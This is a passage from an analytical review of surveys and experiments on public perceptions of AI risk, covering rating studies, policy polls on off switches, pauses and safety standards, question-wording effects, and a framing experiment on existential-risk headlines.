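| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −46 | −24 | 44 | −51 |
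| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −34 | 57 | 46 | 3 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −43 | −76 | 31 | −81 |
| leads to personal loneliness | 26 | 40 | −44 | −22 | 18 | −48 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 13 | 38 | −33 | 67 | 62 | −59 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 16 | 79 | 5 | 61 |

Experts saw less risk overall (+19) and more benefit (+15) than the public, but they thought it much more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people, and rated this as riskier. That fits the FrameWorks interviews, in which people overlooked bias in the systems themselves. The largest gaps in the other direction were over loneliness, loss of control and the end of humanity, which the public considered much more likely.

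### How risk and benefit add up

Brauner and colleagues then used regression, which finds the weights that best predict one rating from others. Across the 71 statements, the public's average ratings followed this rule closely:

value ≈ 1 + 0.67 × benefit − 0.49 × risk

Medical diagnosis, for example, scored 32 for benefit and 21 for risk. The rule predicts a value of about 13, and the actual value was 16. Risk and benefit together accounted for 96.5% of the variation in value between statements, while likelihood had almost no correlation with value. Each figure averages about 230 people, which cancels most of the noise, so the 96.5% doesn't mean that one could predict an individual's opinion this well.

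A separate regression compared people instead of statements, using each person's average ratings. For the public, benefit had a weight of 0.70 and risk 0.36, a ratio of about two to one. For experts, the weights were 0.62 and 0.20, or about three to one. Brauner and colleagues conclude that risk counts for less than benefit in both groups, and for less among experts than among the public.

A respondent who is wary of letting an AI read their scans but still glad that the hospital has one is giving benefit more weight than risk. But the regression could produce the same result because "useful" and "positive" are nearly the same question. Their averages had a correlation of 0.90 across the statements. People who dislike something also tend to call it both useless and risky, which makes it hard to say how much each judgement contributes. And someone whose opinion of AI diagnosis depends little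 on its risks may still want the software strictly tested.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

This way of measuring risk goes back to the 1970s, when the psychologist Paul Slovic worked with Baruch Fischhoff, who later helped develop the mental models method. They had people rate hazards such as nuclear power, handguns and X-rays on many qualities, and found that the ratings fell mostly along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and imposed without consent. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Unfamiliarity mattered much less.

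Brauner and colleagues didn't ask about either dimension, so we can compare their results with Slovic's only roughly. Dread fits the risk ratings fairly well. After the statement about crime, the highest-rated statements were that AI "supervises our private life", "determines warfare", "administers justice" and "makes political decisions". All of these involve power over people who can't easily refuse it. The obvious exception is human extinction, the most catastrophic statement on the list, which had only a middling risk rating.

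Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation, since crime and surveillance are old harms. People who felt readier to use AI did see slightly less risk, and older people slightly more, but age, sex and two measures of readiness together explained only 6% of the differences in how much risk people saw.

### Concern, probability and severity

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. When they had to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse therefore came first in both countries, though the 52% may include people who fear terrorists using AI to cause a catastrophe as well as people thinking of fraud.

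The 73% measures concern, not the share of Americans who expect AI to wipe out humanity. Concern is how much something troubles a person, probability is how likely they think it is, and severity is how bad it would be if it happened. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% has good reason to be very concerned, since a 2% chance of eight billion deaths equals 160 million deaths on average. Someone else may be certain that AI will fill the internet with dull articles but hardly care.

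*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) describes one standard definition of risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, but ordinary ratings don't follow it reliably. The Germans rated extinction as less risky than AI judges, although extinction is more severe and they thought it more likely, so "risk" can't have meant either severity or likelihood to them. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) treats seeing a threat as necessary but not sufficient for fear, so a person may recognise a danger without being afraid of it.

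The value ratings should have been clearer, because the question asked how good or bad each development would be if it came true. Yet the public rated the destruction of humanity at −43, about the same as personal loneliness, and hardly anyone can really believe the two are equally bad. Half of the respondents finished the questionnaire in under ten minutes, and careless answers pull an average towards the middle of the scale. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick reactions rather than careful assessments. It is probably good enough to show that people worry more about surveillance than about AI teachers, but not to show how bad they think extinction would be.

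*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) avoids some of this confusion by having American voters and AI experts rate the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios separately. Voters thought existential risks were more likely than experts did. They also rated misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, as more likely than experts did, and as more damaging relative to other risks. So the two groups differ about extinction at least partly because they disagree about how likely it is. Likelihood was also where the German public and experts differed most.

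### Who wants to slow down or ban AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) relates such beliefs to policy views, using the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults in mid-2023. The paper uses two scores, each an average of three seven-point questions. One measures support for slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. The other measures support for banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

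Perceived risk predicted both scores better than anything else in the model. Among people alike in age, sex, income, politics and trust, those whose perceived risk was 1.6 points higher (one standard deviation) were predicted to score about 0.8 points higher on slowing AI down and about one point higher on bans. Adding perceived risk raised the share of variation the model explained from 28% to 46% for slowing and from 20% to 46% for bans.

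People who trusted AI technologies were less supportive of both slowing AI and bans. Those who trusted AI companies were also less supportive of slowing AI, but they weren't clearly more opposed to bans after the model controlled for perceived risk. Trust in government by itself had almost no correlation with support for either measure, because people who trust the government also tend to trust companies and AI. Among people who were equally worried and trusted companies and AI equally, those with more trust in government were somewhat more supportive of both measures. This makes sense, since two of the three questions in the trust score ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and there is little point in asking a government to slow AI down if it can't.

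The risk score is less useful for finding out which danger matters, because it averages agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the USA and future generations. Someone worried about their grandchildren's jobs could therefore have a similar score to someone worried about extinction. Agreement was lowest for extinction, at 3.9 on a scale where 4 is neutral, and highest for harm to future generations, at 5.1.

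### Values and the word "government"

Perceived benefit, which dominated the German ratings, seems to matter much less for regulation. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021. They asked whether AI should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government". They also measured four values:

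- Individualism: people should look after themselves without interference from society.
- Egalitarianism: there should be more equality between groups that differ in race, sex, wealth or power.
- Risk aversion: a general dislike of taking risks in life.
- Techno-scepticism: discomfort with new technology and distrust of the people who develop it.

People who expected AI to benefit them or society were much more willing to see it used, but that expectation made little difference to whether they wanted it regulated. The full model explained about 20% of the variation in support for government regulation. Removing the effects of perceived benefit lowered this to 19%, while removing the effects of the four values lowered it to 8%.

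Older and more conservative people were less keen both on using AI and on having the government regulate it. These views are compatible, since someone can distrust AI and distrust the government more. Many people also preferred "careful management" to government regulation, perhaps because they want companies or universities to do the managing. In the AIMS data, by contrast, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to support bans before the model adjusted for perceived risk. Opinion may have changed in the two years between the surveys. The questions also differed, and the phrase "regulated by the government" may put conservatives off more than a ban on superhuman AI does.

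### Too strict, but still in favour of a law

A result from Germany looks harder to reconcile. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a government telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. It used a Bayesian network, which links answers that help to predict each other and estimates how likely one answer is given another. Overall, 90% of people wanted legal requirements for AI. Among those who called the European Union's AI regulation too strict, the estimate was still 72.9%.

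These answers are logically consistent, just as a driver can think a speed limit of 30 is too low and still want a speed limit. The regulation was also only a proposal at the time, so these people may have wanted a milder law instead. Their support was lower than the 93.4% among people who thought the regulation was not strict enough, as one would expect if people answered consistently. The group had at most about 170 people, so the 72.9% could be off by about seven points.

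Some of them may have said yes just to be agreeable. "Should there be legal requirements for AI?" is easy to say yes to, especially on the telephone and when the question mentions no downside. The AIMS survey allows a rough check, because it asked people both whether they supported and whether they opposed regulation that slows AI down. On a seven-point scale, a consistent person's two answers should add up to 8. The averages were 4.9 and 3.4, which add up to 8.3, so the tendency to agree seems to have raised each average only slightly. However, that survey took place online in another country, and people who disagree with everything could have offset those who agree with everything.

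Different interpretations of the wording probably explain more here than agreeableness does. One person may take "legal requirements" to mean basic rules on fraud and privacy, and "EU regulation" to mean paperwork from Brussels. Only about 23% of the sample had heard of the regulation, yet only 8% said they didn't know whether it was strict enough, so at least two-thirds judged the strictness of a regulation they had never heard of. Some of those judgements are probably non-attitudes, and others may express a general feeling about the EU or AI.

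### Do different fears go with different measures?

There is little direct evidence on this, and the best comes from the same German survey, which asked people who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, to explain why in their own words. The survey team sorted the answers, and Cremaschi and colleagues grouped them into job loss, loss of control, misuse and weak regulation, data and misinformation, and wider effects on society. The worries a person mentioned explained about 0% of the variation in support for legal requirements. Voting intention predicted support better, with support at 95% on the left and 87% on the right.

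People may still choose measures according to the danger they fear. "Legal requirements" could mean protection for workers, limits on surveillance or safety tests for the most powerful models, so people with different fears could all say yes. And when about 90% say yes, there is little variation left to explain. Quinnipiac's poll has the same limitation, with 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. However the answers overlap, at least 73% of those more worried about misuse and at least 58% of those more worried about autonomous agents must have supported the standards.

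People who fear losing control of AI are more likely to want stricter rules. Of the Germans who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU regulation was not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. But this shows how strict people want the rules to be, not what they want them to cover. In the 71-statement study, 45% chose human control and supervision as the most important aim of AI governance, while 13% chose transparency. Someone who fears an AI takeover could choose human control, but so could someone who wants a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis, and Brauner and colleagues report this choice separately from the ratings of particular dangers.

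O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about six uses of AI. Public support for government regulation was somewhat higher for autonomous weapons and crime prediction than for the other uses, but answers were similar overall. The answers of 425 students finishing a graduate AI course varied much more across the six uses. A better test would ask people which danger worries them most and then have them choose between specific measures, such as retraining for workers, labels on AI-made pictures and limits on training powerful models.

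### Why a correlation isn't enough

As with the interviews, even a clear match wouldn't show that the fear had produced the preference. The preference could have come first, or a third factor could have produced both. In the AIMS data, for example, perceived risk and support for bans correlate at 0.64. Suppose general suspicion of technology correlates at 0.8 with each. That alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them, even if neither affected the other.

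This is plausible. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured techno-scepticism partly by asking whether technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", which is close to asking about AI risk itself. Bullock and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing people with similar levels of trust in AI, companies and government, but trust is only part of general suspicion, and a few survey questions measure trust imperfectly. They acknowledge that they couldn't test causation.

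More elaborate statistical models don't settle what causes what. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out that a model with different causal arrows could fit their data equally well. Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some arrows in advance, including any from opinions about AI to voting intention, so their analysis couldn't have shown that fear of AI changes votes. Researchers can avoid the problem by randomly assigning people to see different pictures of danger, such as headlines about extinction or headlines about harms that AI already causes.

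## Policy polls: what people support and how much the wording matters

Most of the rating surveys covered regulation in general. Policy polls cover particular measures, such as safety tests, a pause or an off switch, and campaigners quote the results to politicians. The most informative polls are those in which people must choose between measures, because almost anyone will support a safety measure when no alternative or downside is mentioned.

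Some of these polls have random samples and some don't. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a random-sample poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Quinnipiac University (2026) telephones random numbers. The respondents in *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) had signed up to take online surveys. The institute is a US group that wants stricter rules for advanced AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm.

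The table also includes CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and an older poll on a pause, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, which Elsey and Moss (2023) ran for the think tank Rethink Priorities. *Appendix C* compares the Centre for the Governance of AI's 2018 survey of Americans with figures from Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme.

| Measure | Question or choice | Result | Date and sample | Source |
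|---|---|---|---|---|
| More regulation | Whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not" | 74% no, 13% yes | March 2026; 1,397 US adults | Quinnipiac University |
| Careful management | AI and robots should be carefully managed | EU: 88% agree, 7% disagree. US: 82% agree, 6% disagree | EU: 2018 or earlier. US: 2018; 2,000 adults | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Human control | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 8 in 10 "extremely" or "very" important | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 US adults | Labow |
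| Safety standards | Mandatory standards for the most advanced AI, or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 US likely voters | AI Policy Institute |
| Safety tests | Support or oppose mandatory testing before release | 71% support, 13% oppose | Same poll | AI Policy Institute |
| Off switch | Agree or disagree that the strongest AI needs an off switch that is certain to work | 86% agreed, 6% disagreed | Same poll | AI Policy Institute |
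| Slowing down | Whether to slow or stop AI development | Americans want to slow it but not stop it | September 2026; Americans | CBS News |
| Pause | Support or oppose a pause on certain kinds of AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose | 14 April 2023; 2,444 US adults | Elsey and Moss |
| Temporary ban | A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 US likely voters | AI Policy Institute |
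| No superintelligence | Support or oppose companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose | Late September 2026; 1,000 US registered voters | Mousicos |

Americans supported nearly everything on the list except a ban, and Europeans supported careful management just as strongly. Even in Romania, the least enthusiastic EU country, 75% agreed that AI and robots should be carefully managed. Agreeing commits people to very little, though, because nobody advocates careless management. Most of these questions also don't mention trade-offs. The main exceptions are polls that ask people to weigh safety against competition with China.

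Democrats and Republicans mostly agree on the measures too. The AI Policy Institute found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted the off switch. The widest party gap it found on any measure was 11 points, on export controls, which more Republicans supported.

### A ban with 82%, 63% or 21% support

Support for holding back the most powerful systems varied widely within the AI Policy Institute's June poll. In an agree-or-disagree question, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Two other questions offered a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's. Respondents chose the ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%, but chose mandatory standards over the ban by 66% to 21%.

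These voters may have been consistent. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban in one question and reject it in the other. At least 42% of the sample (63 minus 21) preferred the ban to no regulation but didn't prefer it to standards. Since 13% were unsure when choosing between the ban and standards, at least 29% must have ranked the three options in that order. A ranking is a policy preference in the full sense, and theirs passed a basic test of consistency.

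The wording favored the standards option, though, because the standards were described as including guardrails that would stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control. A voter who takes that description at face value has little reason to want a ban, because the standards would already achieve the ban's purpose. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build such guardrails.

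The question about an off switch has the same problem. It did not specify whether the switch would be control over the specialised chips that AI runs on, the power to revoke access to a model, or a way to cut electricity to a data centre, all of which the institute lists as possibilities. The institute also notes that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem.

If nobody yet knows how to guarantee a shutdown, a law that requires the guarantee is a ban for now. Yet 86% wanted the guarantee and 66% preferred standards to a ban, so at least 52% of the sample held both views. They probably assumed that an off switch is easy to build. The poll doesn't show what they would want if it turned out to be hard.

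Support for banning local data centres also depended on the alternative. It was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when it was one with guardrails, including safety requirements and retraining for workers. The institute reasonably concludes that voters most clearly oppose data centres without rules.

However, it overstates support when it reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a data centre with guardrails. Only 47% of voters chose one over having no data centre. The higher figures seem to come from a different question, in which voters chose between a regulated data centre and an unregulated one, and 73% overall chose the regulated one. Voters who wanted no data centre would still have chosen the regulated one or said they weren't sure.

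### Middle answers and "not sure"

Giving people an easy way to avoid taking sides can also change a poll's result. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five national random-sample surveys from 2026 for the website Our World in Data. Pew Research Center (2026) let people say they were "equally concerned and excited" about AI, and 37% did. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, without offering a similar middle answer.

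Two more pairs of questions allow a similar comparison. On the pace of AI development, 16% chose the "not sure" option in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), while the answers in the AP-NORC poll left only about 1% undecided. The other pair comes from Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides by a firm that tests political messages for Democrats. The firm asked about optimism in two ways, and 43% of people chose neither optimism nor pessimism on one question, compared with 15% on the other.

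| Topic | Many people take neither side | Fewer people take neither side |
|---|---|---|
| Overall view of AI | Pew: 52% negative, 9% positive | Quinnipiac: 55% negative, 34% positive |
| Pace of development | Pew: 63% too fast, 21% about right or too slow | AP-NORC: 64% too fast, 35% about right or too slow |
| Optimism | Blue Rose: 39% pessimistic, 18% optimistic | Blue Rose: 41% pessimistic, 44% optimistic |

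In all three rows the negative share hardly changes, while the opposite share rises by 14 to 26 points. This suggests that people who dislike AI say so whatever the options are, and that many people in the middle, if they have to choose, lean mildly towards AI or at least towards leaving it alone. Strong feelings are mostly negative. In an Ipsos survey that Roser includes, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

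This is only suggestive, because nobody randomly assigned the questions. Being excited also isn't the same as expecting more good than harm, and Pew asked about pace seven months before AP-NORC did. Changing the wording doesn't always matter. In November 2021, Pew defined AI for respondents and called it "computer programs", and 37% were more concerned than excited. By December 2022 it had dropped this wording, and the share was 38%.

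Roser's main finding, that more Americans are negative about AI than positive, holds in all five surveys. But the ratio of negative to positive is nearly six to one in Pew's survey and about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's, so a politician who quotes only one ratio could badly misjudge how many voters have reservations about AI and how many are hostile to it.

Blue Rose's result of 44% optimistic to 41% pessimistic is an exception to the title of Roser's article. He deliberately excluded surveys like it because they use online panels, and he accepts only random samples. Panels that anyone can join attract some people who click through without reading. As an example, Roser cites a poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked a random sample the same question and found 3%. The AI Policy Institute's finding of 86% support for an off switch also comes from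 panels that anyone can join, so anyone who dismisses Blue Rose's figure for that reason should also be wary of the institute's.

### Adding the other side's argument

In 2023, more than a thousand technology leaders and others signed an open letter calling for a pause on certain kinds of AI research. The polling firm YouGov asked Americans about it in three ways and found 58% to 61% in favour. Elsey and Moss thought that mentioning so many signatories might push people towards agreeing, so their question mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed. They found 51% in favour.

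Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral wording may explain the drop. That may be partly right, but one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of the opposing view and still found 60% in favour and 21% against. The brief counterargument seems to have reduced support for the pause very little. Compared with that version, Elsey and Moss found nine points less support but only four points more opposition, so most of the difference was in people who took no side.

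A longer and harsher counterargument can shift support much more. In 2024, California considered Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of advanced AI run safety tests and held them liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken proper precautions. The American Prospect reported that AI Policy Institute polls found 59% of respondents in favour in July and 65% in early August.

After critics objected to its earlier polling, the AI Policy Institute wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten voters still supported SB1047 after reading arguments from both sides. A rival poll from the Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The Chamber's poll began with a warning that "burdensome regulations" might drive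 companies and jobs out of the state.

The Chamber's poll also had a neutral option, which 26% chose. That could explain some of the missing support, but not why opposition was nearly twice as high as in the joint poll. Most Californians had probably never read the bill, so the introduction would have been most of what they knew about it. If Zaller and Feldman are right, they would have based their answers on the considerations it had just given them. A Democratic strategist told The American Prospect that the joint poll was "a much fairer question", and it is the better guide to what voters think after hearing both sides. But it doesn't predict how a referendum would go, because one side may be able to afford more advertising.

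Nearly identical questions can get different answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs, and 41% opposed it. Elsey and Moss asked almost the same question in April and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed. The samples differed and three months had passed, and either could matter as much as a change of wording.

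The two polls' results differed even more on whether AI would do more good than harm. Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected more good, compared with 48% of Elsey and Moss's. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines. Elsey and Moss also offered more answers for degrees of good and harm, and only 19% of their respondents were neutral, while 46% of Monmouth's said the good and harm would be equal.

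Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed this literature in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and concluded that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. They also found few high-quality surveys that repeat the same questions over the years. Without such surveys, it is hard to tell a change in opinion from a difference between pollsters.

### Agreeing to be agreeable

Acquiescence is survey researchers' term for saying yes just to be agreeable. It is most likely to matter when the statement sounds sensible and the respondent hasn't thought about it before, which describes a question about off switches quite well.

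The AI Policy Institute used three question formats in its June poll. Its three agree-or-disagree statements, all about keeping control of AI, averaged 84% agreement. Three questions about whether people supported or opposed some form of testing or review averaged 65% support, and five forced choices between more and less oversight averaged 68% for more. The gap of 16 to 19 points may partly reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, but it doesn't measure that tendency because the three sets of questions were about different things. People may care more about control than about formal reviews. The institute could have tested for acquiescence by giving half the sample the opposite statement, that the most powerful systems don't need a guaranteed off switch, and seeing whether about 86% disagreed.

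Agreeing with two opposite-sounding statements doesn't prove acquiescence either. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans said that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% said it would have valuable ones. At least a fifth must have said both, but a technology can easily have both kinds of outcome. Respondents also didn't agree with every statement, since only 39.7% thought AI would let us control nature in ways that humans shouldn't.

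A poll without a "not sure" option can hide how many people have no opinion. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's 2018 survey, about a quarter said they didn't know whether new technology would create more jobs than it destroyed, while 12% had no answer on whether AI needs careful management. The jobs question requires a forecast, whereas people can approve of careful management without knowing anything about AI. A low share of "not sure" answers may therefore mean that a question is easy rather than that people have thought about it. Elsey and Moss warned that the topic was new to most of their respondents and that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions", another name for non-attitudes.

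### Does the term matter?

Interviews show that people picture very different things when they hear "AI", but the choice of term made little difference to policy support in a 2018 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The survey randomly assigned respondents to read that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed. Average agreement was about 1.5 on a scale where 2 meant total agreement, and the three groups differed by less than 0.1, which could easily be chance.

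In another experiment in the same survey, respondents read one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and said which of ten applications used it. The term made a clear difference for nine of them, including Google Search, driverless cars and factory robots, but not for social robots that interact with people. Some respondents weren't paying attention, since those who rushed were less likely to tick "robots" when the term was "robotics".

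Together, these results suggest that a term can change what people have in mind without changing how carefully they want the technology managed. But the test was weak, because nearly everyone wanted careful management, which left the three groups little room to differ. A more divisive question, such as whether to ban the technology or make companies pay for damage, might have shown a difference between people thinking of factory robots and people thinking of search engines. The experiment also predates ChatGPT by four years, and "AI" probably brings different things to mind now.

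Answers do seem to depend on how powerful the AI in the question is. In the 2018 survey, average support on a five-point scale was 0.24 points lower for developing high-level machine intelligence than for developing AI. Recent questions about very powerful AI get much more negative answers than questions about AI in general. Blue Rose found that 69% of people thought smarter-than-human AI would be mostly harmful, while only 39% to 41% were pessimistic about AI in general.

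In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns against unsafe AI, a majority wanted expert-level AI either never built or built only after someone confirms that it is safe and controllable. An even larger share said this of superhuman AI. Combining "never" with "not until it is safe" produces a larger headline figure, but the two answers lead to different laws.

### The dispute over Blue Rose

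Blue Rose's slides drew an angry response from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that favours rapid technological change. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls the survey a messaging document for the Democratic Party. Its best example is a question about the government's priorities:

- One choice was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit" (58%).
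- The other was to give technology companies incentives to innovate and beat the rest of the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs" (20%).

ITIF is right that this is a false choice. A government could both fund retraining and encourage innovation, and someone who wants both could only answer "not sure", which 22% chose. The wording also makes one side sound greedy. In a similarly flawed question, Blue Rose asked how to pay for a programme to protect workers and offered only a tax on the companies that profit most from AI or a tax on people with more than $50 million. The answers may show whom voters would rather tax, but not whether they want the programme.

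Other parts of ITIF's criticism are weaker, such as its complaint that Blue Rose primed respondents with talk of an economy "rigged for the elite." That phrase comes from a question in a December 2025 survey, and the question about workers and profits comes from a separate survey in March 2026. The slides put the two together, which is slanted presentation but didn't affect the answers.

ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying the result that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI and 41% pessimistic. Those figures are on the same slide as the 69% who expect superintelligent AI to be harmful, under a heading that begins "Americans aren't wholly anti-AI". Like Blue Rose, ITIF picked the numbers that suited it. It calls the 44% and 41% the "actual public sentiment" and leaves out the slide's other optimism question, in which pessimists outnumbered optimists by 39% to 18%.

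Blue Rose's polling had a partisan purpose. The slides end with tests of which videos win support for Democrats, including one that claims AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. But a partisan pollster can still draw a decent sample, and there is little sign that Blue Rose's respondents were unusually alarmed. Of those respondents, 57% said AI was moving too fast, six points fewer than in Pew's random sample the following month.

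### Popular but not pressing

A measure can have wide support even if people don't care much about it. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss found that 51% of Americans backed a pause, but 72% worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives. Only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war.

By January 2026, according to Blue Rose Research, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other over the past year. Later polls also put it near the bottom. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts what Congress's top priority should be, and 1% said AI. In Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of 1,012 voters named AI as the biggest of 16 issues, and 4% put it first or second.

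A list can understate an issue by splitting it up or describing it badly, so an open question is a useful check. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked people in June to name the most important political issue in their own words. Climate had its own category, with 1% of answers, but AI did not, so anyone who named it was counted under another category or among the 6% for "other".

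AI looks urgent in answers to other questions. In May, the same month as Navigator's survey, 77% of registered voters told Fox News (2026) that addressing AI regulation was extremely or very urgent. Both results can be accurate, because Fox News asked about AI alone and people can consider many problems urgent. Navigator made people pick one, so choosing AI meant passing over problems like government corruption.

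These rankings probably miss some concern about AI that people express as concern about other issues. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry about AI is that self-driving trucks will take his job. If a pollster asked him to name the country's biggest problem, he might well say jobs or the economy.

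The rankings also predate the autumn of 2026. Ortutay and Sanders reported that by October, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and data centres had become prominent in major election races. AI may have risen in the rankings since, as 74% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll expected.

Low salience helps explain why wording can matter so much. People who rarely think about AI policy have few arguments of their own to weigh against those in the question. They also have little guidance from politicians they trust. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. For now, voters may first hear what a bill would do from its supporters or opponents.

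## Experiments that change how the danger is described

People who see more danger in AI also tend to want more restrictions on it. Experiments can test whether the fear causes people to want restrictions. If it does, giving a randomly chosen group a text that makes them more afraid should also increase their support for restrictions.

Most of these experiments use emphasis framing, so the results say less about robustness to wording than about the match between danger and measure.

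### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Some critics say that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. This could affect policy as well as how people feel. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which makes sense for addressing some current harms but may do nothing about existential risk.

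*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the critics' claim on 10,800 people. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with their opening lines about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

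In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. They realised that this question mixed up several things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

The table shows how the existential risk headlines changed people's ratings, with corrected p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so on average three or four would fall below 0.05 even if the headlines had no effect. The correction raises the p-values to allow for this.

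| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

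The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. An increase of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of readers moving up one step on the five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose, though usually by amounts that could be due to chance.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which only just missed the threshold. On its own, it would be decent evidence that the critics are right. But in Study 3, which used the same question with more people, the rating rose slightly. Judging from the uncorrected p-values, the Study 3 results are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.2 points on any of its ten-point ratings of immediate harms, so if five headlines do distract people, the effect is small.

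Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. Oddly, they rated the impact of both about equally. Similarly, German respondents in a study by Brauner and colleagues rated the end of humanity about as negatively as loneliness.

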